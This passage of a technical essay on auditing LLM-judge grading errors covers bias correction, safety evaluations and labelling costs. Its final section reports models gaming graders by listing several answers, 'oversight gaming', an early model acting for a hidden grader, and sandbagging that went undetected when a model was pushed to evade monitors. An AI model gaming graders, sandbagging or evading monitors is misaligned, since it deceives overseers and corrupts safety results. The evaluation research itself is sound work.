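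The next test used real answers to MMLU-Pro from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The answers were multiple-choice letters, so a program could check them without human labelling. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the question and the model's reasoning with the final letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample.

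In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%. The table gives Gemma 3's score minus Qwen 2.5's in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.094 | 0.181 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.382 | 0.528 |
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw gap | −12.7 | −11.5 |
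| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made its false lead 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4. Both intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin. The main cause was unequal sensitivity, as both judges accepted about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers but at least 97% of Qwen's.

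PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. Fiedler takes this as evidence that even PPI++ performs poorly when J is so low. The published error rates suggest that much of the overstatement was due to chance in choosing the sample. They imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of the 239 labelled questions correctly and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled sample when the judge is poor, so its estimates reflected that larger gap. Because both judges used the same sample, the two high estimates are not independent.

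In mathematics the models were almost tied, with a true gap of +0.3 points. The shared correction gave a gap of −8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge and −5.7 with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave −0.9 and −0.8, respectively. In law, the raw gap from Mistral Large was almost exactly right, but only because the judge had inflated both models' scores by similar amounts, more than doubling each.

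These values of J are low because the judges had no reference answer and could not see the final choice. A judge that compares names with a reference should do much better, so reversals this large are less likely. The mathematics result is still relevant because leading models often differ by only a few points.

### What J can and cannot diagnose

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a correction. A low J is a clear warning because the margin of error of a Rogan–Gladen estimate is roughly proportional to 1/J.

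A small difference in J is less reassuring, because differences in sensitivity and specificity can cancel. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for model A and 0.88 for model B, while its specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.99 for B. J is 0.87 for both. If B's true score is 3%, correcting its reported score with A's sensitivity and specificity gives 0.7%. In the mathematics test, the interval for Mistral Large's difference in J included zero, but the interval for its difference in sensitivity did not. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

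This can take a lot of labels. Reliably telling a sensitivity of 90% from one of 70% takes about 60 correct answers from each model. If 3% of a model's answers are correct, finding 60 takes about 2,000 random labels, which is enough for people to grade the whole benchmark instead. PPI++ avoids the problem if each model has its own random sample, because it doesn't need a precise estimate of sensitivity.

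### When to correct and what to report

If people can label a random sample of each model's answers, PPI++ is usually the best choice. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when the labels come from a set with a different base rate and there is good evidence that the judge's two error rates also hold for the answers being scored. This could be true of successive versions of one model, after a check on a small new sample.

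When there are too few labels to correct a score reliably, publishing the raw score with its measured bias is better than publishing a corrected one. For the invented grader on the hard benchmark, a Rogan–Gladen estimate based on fewer than about 60 random labels would typically be further from the truth than the raw score. Correction is also suspect when the corrected score falls outside the range from 0% to 100%, or when the reported rate is so low that false matches could plausibly explain all of it. For this reason, Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result and published the judge's net bias beside them. Reporting a negative estimate as zero hides the problem, because a reader may take the zero as a finding about the model.

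A results table should let readers redo the correction. The example below continues the comparison of models A and B, using invented counts and 500 random labels for each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 112 of 2,000 (5.6%) | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) |
| Correct according to people | 14 of 500 | 16 of 500 |
| Sensitivity | 12 of 14 | 11 of 16 |
| Specificity | 473 of 486 | 469 of 484 |
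| Net bias | +2.2 points | +2.0 points |
| PPI++ score, 95% interval | 3.0% (1.8–4.2%) | 3.1% (1.8–4.5%) |

Counts are more useful than percentages here, because "12 of 14" shows that the sensitivity estimate rests on only 14 answers. A note below the table should name the judge, its prompt and the correction method, and explain how the labelled answers were chosen. It should also state whether the error rates come from the same model and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.

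The gap between the models needs its own interval. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a gap of −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +1.7, so the data don't support ranking either model first. When both models answer the same questions, their results tend to be correlated, so Fiedler recalculates the gap on many random samples of the questions, always keeping the two models' answers to a question together.

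## Auditing answer matching in safety evaluations

The same grading error can make a model look safer on one test and more dangerous on another. If a grader fails to recognise a correct name on a test of knowledge about pathogens, the model appears to know less than it does, which is falsely reassuring. On a test of factual accuracy, the same error makes the model appear less reliable than it is. In the table, a match means that the grader finds the reference name or fact in the model's reply.

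| What the test measures | Error that makes the model look safer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Missed match | The model gives a chemical's older name and the grader marks it wrong |
| Factual accuracy | False match | The model names the father of the right person and the grader accepts it |
| Honesty about a sensitive fact | False match | The grader credits the model with a fact that it left out |
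| Keeping a secret | Missed match | The model leaks a code name in another spelling |
| Protecting a person's identity | Missed match | The model gives a maiden name that the grader doesn't know |

Evaluators who want a cautious estimate should look hardest for the error in the middle column.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Many of these tests avoid name matching by using multiple choice. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), for example, measures recall with the WMDP benchmark, which has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, each with four options. The grader only has to compare letters, but models can sometimes guess the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) dropped every WMDP biology question that three other models could answer from the options alone. This removed nearly a third of the biology questions, leaving 868.

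Evaluators therefore use open questions too. OpenAI's June 2026 system card for the model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 lists two open-ended tests of laboratory troubleshooting and a closed-ended test of biorisk knowledge. SecureBio, which evaluates models' biological capabilities, uses both multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions graded by rubric. Few of these tests ask only for a name, so names matter mainly within longer answers, such as when a rubric gives a point for naming a particular enzyme.

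Grading errors matter most when a score is close to a threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade short answers about laboratory protocols, with an expert baseline of 54%. If GPT-4o had the 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity of the invented grader from the first section, a model that answered 57% of the questions correctly would score 52.6%. It would wrongly appear to be behind the experts if their true accuracy was 54%. But if the same grader had produced the experts' 54% score, their true accuracy would be 58.6%, and the model would actually be behind. A comparison with people is therefore fair only if the grader has the same error rates on their answers as on the model's.

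Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checks for this. Its open questions usually get replies of 100 to 400 words. Experts write grading notes for each question, and an LLM judge uses them to mark the reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not answered. When AISI tests a much more capable model or one from a new family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers on each evaluation. AISI then makes two comparisons:

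- *Krippendorff's alpha* measures how well the judge agrees with the experts, beyond chance. It can treat "correct" against "partially correct" as a smaller disagreement than "correct" against "incorrect". AISI typically sees values of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets.
- The other comparison gives the judge's net bias for each source of answers, including people.

By the second measure, AISI had found no sign of judges favouring their own outputs. Neither measure separates false matches from missed matches.

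Two rules in AISI's example prompt could hide hazardous knowledge. Under the first, the judge must accept direct synonyms but may not use information from outside the grading notes. Judges often need outside information to recognize synonyms, so a strict judge could reject a correct chemical name. Listing the synonyms in the notes would solve this. Under the second, the judge must mark a reply as "not answered" if it implies concerns about safety or legality, and must choose that label when in doubt. A model that named the right substance and added a warning could get no credit for naming it. It would be safer to record separately whether the model expressed concerns and whether it gave the answer.

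More elaborate instructions don't necessarily make a better grader. Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested five grading methods in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026). One of their datasets has 48 answers to open-ended biology questions, each with a list of 1 to 22 items that a good answer should contain. GPT-4.1, given the whole rubric in one prompt, differed from the experts' average score by 12% of the scale. Three people with no more than introductory biology courses differed by 19%. Checking one item at a time reduced the error for three smaller models but increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, though most of these differences could be due to chance.

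In a test on replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 10% to 44% when it used a rubric refined with another prompt. None of the graders was a reasoning model, so newer graders may handle long instructions better. Average error also doesn't show the direction of the errors, which Dev and colleagues chart separately.

### Tests of factual accuracy

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that models answer without looking anything up. The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the net score is the share of correct replies minus the share of incorrect ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly lower than the older Mythos 5, but the difference is within the error bars. The card's section on this test doesn't name the grader or give its error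 rates.

Those rates matter because each missed match both removes a correct answer and adds an incorrect one. If the grader wrongly rejected 2% of all replies, the net score would be four percentage points too low. Mythos 5.1 also abstained less often than Mythos 5, so the grader had more of its names to judge and could distort the two models' scores by different amounts.

Some judges look for false statements instead of comparing the reply with a reference. Suppose a question asks about one chemist and the model describes another with a similar name. If the judge's only instruction is to check for false claims about the first chemist, it may notice that the reply is about the wrong person and still pass it, because the reply makes no claims about the right one. In record-linkage terms, the judge treats a complete lack of evidence as agreement. A more capable judge might do the same, since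 it would be following its instructions.

A judge will miss some failures unless it first checks whether the reply is about the right person and counts it as a failure if it isn't. Missed failures lower the reported failure rate, but that rate is a true lower bound only if the judge never marks a good reply as a failure.

### Tests of concealed facts and identities

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested whether Chinese open-weight models would tell the truth about topics that they are trained to censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 reference facts, which the researchers produced in four steps:

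1. GPT-4.1-mini, which answers freely on these topics, answered each question 20 times.
2. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single facts.
3. Software grouped facts with similar meanings and removed the duplicates.
4. Gemini 3 Flash checked the remaining facts, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers.

Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies, marking each fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. If it had learned something false about a person, it could approve a wrong reference and then mark a truthful reply as a contradiction.

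The results for GPT-4.1-mini give a partial check on grading errors, because the facts came from its own answers. On average, its replies mentioned 82% of the facts, and 3.9% of the replies contradicted at least one. For Qwen3-32B, a censored model, the figures were 45% and 37%. Even if every contradiction found in GPT-4.1-mini's replies was a grading error, a similar error rate could explain only a small part of Qwen's 37%. However, this check can't measure grading errors on evasive replies, where they may be more common.

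A reply about the wrong person would count as "not mentioned" under this grading prompt, because it doesn't explicitly contradict the fact. It would therefore not add to the measure of falsehoods, but it would lower the share of facts mentioned. Casademunt and colleagues report both measures.

They also combine ten replies to each question, and count a fact as disclosed if more replies mention it than contradict it. If no reply contradicts the fact, one false match is enough to count it as disclosed, which makes the model look more honest. If the grader wrongly finds a fact in 1% of replies that omit it, and its errors are independent, it will make at least one such error in ten replies nearly 10% of the time.

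In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying they knew it. In one setting, the secret was a single word, such as "gold", and a second model had one guess at it. In another, the model gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing it, and the second model chose between two answers, which requires no name matching. The researchers say the same training would work for other attributes, such as occupation. A grader would then have to decide whether "physician" is a correct guess for "surgeon".

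A test of whether a model reveals a person's identity would need a still wider definition of a match. One of Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's example questions asks for the name of the current UK prime minister, and a reply that gives only the office doesn't answer it. But in an identity test, "the current prime minister" reveals the person as clearly as a name would. A username, a nickname or an unusual combination of job and home town could also identify someone. The grader therefore has to judge whether a reader could work out who the person is, and a list of aliases would cover only some of the ways to do that.

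Naming the wrong person is also unsafe, because it could expose someone uninvolved to suspicion. An identity test should record whether the model identified the right person, someone else, or nobody. If the grader only checks for the right name, a model that names the wrong people will score the same as one that declines to answer.

### One audit procedure

The methods from record linkage and the advice from AISI can be combined into a single procedure:

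1. Write down what counts as the same answer for each question, including the detail required and how to treat partial names and lists. The question must ask for everything that the grading notes require. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give the example of notes that require two items out of five, in which case the question has to ask for two.
2. Store known aliases with the reference answer. When reviewers find a new one, add it and regrade every model.
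3. Keep a graded score for each answer as well as the final verdict.
4. Leave earlier verdicts and the name of the answering model out of the judge's prompt. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rated transcripts of bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more favourably when told that Claude had written them. This is a small bias, but it costs nothing to avoid.
5. Divide the answers into accepted answers, doubtful rejections and other rejections. Take a random sample from each group and record what share was sampled.
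6. Have two people label each sampled answer without seeing the verdict, and a third settle disagreements. Let them look up names and answer "undetermined".
7. Report counts of false matches and missed matches, with separate figures for doubtful names.
8. Correct the score if there are enough labels. Otherwise, publish a range. Calculate it once with all the undetermined answers counted as right and once with them counted as wrong.
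9. Repeat the labelling for each model.

The first two steps need no labelled answers and prevent errors instead of measuring them, so they are the best place to start on a small budget.

Published work already contains parts of this procedure. AISI revises its questions and notes over two or three rounds of trial answers and rechecks its judge on new models. Ravikumar's study of recommended films and toys covers more of the measurement steps, but it measured invented recommendations, not dangerous knowledge or disclosure.

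### What the labels would cost

In RAND's study, non-expert graders earned $60 an hour and took about four hours to grade the 48 biology answers, or about five minutes each. A bare name should take less time. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, people spent a little over a minute on average comparing a response with a reference. A reasonable estimate is therefore one to five minutes per answer, which would cost $1 to $5 at RAND's rate.

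The table applies these rates to the 2,000 invented answers from the first section. The smallest plan is the sample described earlier: all 112 acceptances, the 150 rejections that resemble the reference, and 200 of the other 1,738 rejections. The middle plan checks 600 of those other rejections. Two people label every answer, and about one in ten needs a third. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the true score if the random sample of other rejections contains no correct answers. When people check everything, the column gives the true score.

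| Plan | Answers checked | Human judgments | Cost | Upper limit on true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sample | 462 | 970 | $970–$4,850 | 4.2% |
| Larger sample | 862 | 1,810 | $1,810–$9,050 | 3.3% |
| Every answer | 2,000 | 4,200 | $4,200–$21,000 | 3.0% |

For a test of hazardous knowledge, the larger sample is probably worth the money, because the upper limit is what matters. For a leaderboard of ten models, even the smallest plan would cost $9,700 to $48,500. Specialists who know chemical or gene names would charge more, and the estimate leaves out the time to write rules and collect aliases. The LLM judge could grade all 2,000 answers for only roughly $7, at the price Dev and colleagues report for GPT-4.1 (about $0.16 for 48 answers).

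AISI's 50 expert gradings would cost $50 to $250 at the same rates, with one grader per answer. On a test where the model gets half the questions right, the sample would include about 25 correct answers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 12 points. On the hard benchmark in the table, 50 random answers would have roughly a one in five chance of including no correct ones, in which case researchers could not estimate sensitivity.

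### Where the comparison with record linkage breaks down

Asking a model for identifying details gives the grader more to compare than a bare name, but it may change what the test measures. A model that can name a dangerous compound may not be able to identify its discoverer, and a grader that required both would understate the model's knowledge.

Statistical offices can also link similar files for years, while AI developers change their models and graders within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that graders, datasets and policies change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards. A new judge requires less labelling than a new model, which writes new answers that need their own labels. Human labels describe the answers, so researchers can measure a new judge's errors by running it on answers that are already labelled.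 They may need a few more labels if the new judge makes mistakes in groups that had few answers in the old sample.

The biggest difference from record linkage is that a model may tailor its answer to the grader. People who register a birth rarely try to influence the software that later links the record. A model can improve its chances by listing several names. Suppose it gives a 40% probability to one name, 25% to a second and 15% to a third. If the grader accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, listing all three names raises the model's chance of being marked correct from 40% to 80%.

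On a factuality test, the grader should reject a list of names that includes the right one, or count it as no answer, because the reader still doesn't know which name is right. On a test of hazardous knowledge, rejecting the list could be a mistake, because a list of three substances that includes the right one might be nearly as useful to an attacker as the right name alone. Evaluators could limit the number of names, as Cywiński and colleagues did by allowing one guess at the secret word and five at a hidden instruction. Otherwise, they could report one score for the model's first choice and another for the whole list.

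Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen caution that when an evaluation chooses the best of several replies, a higher score may come from optimising against the grader rather than from better answers. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of five wrong answers 14% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that models take graders into account. OpenAI uses *verbalized metagaming* for cases where a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and *oversight gaming* for cases where the model then acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found cases where an early version of Mythos 5.1 seemed to act as if a hidden grader were checking its work. Most of the transcripts came from that early version, and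 monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common this behavior is. Neither finding shows that models choose between names or spellings to influence a grader.

A model could also give a wrong name on purpose to hide what it knows, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Even a perfect grader would mark that answer wrong, so an audit of name matching can't detect it. Anthropic had a grader model rate 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. However, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.
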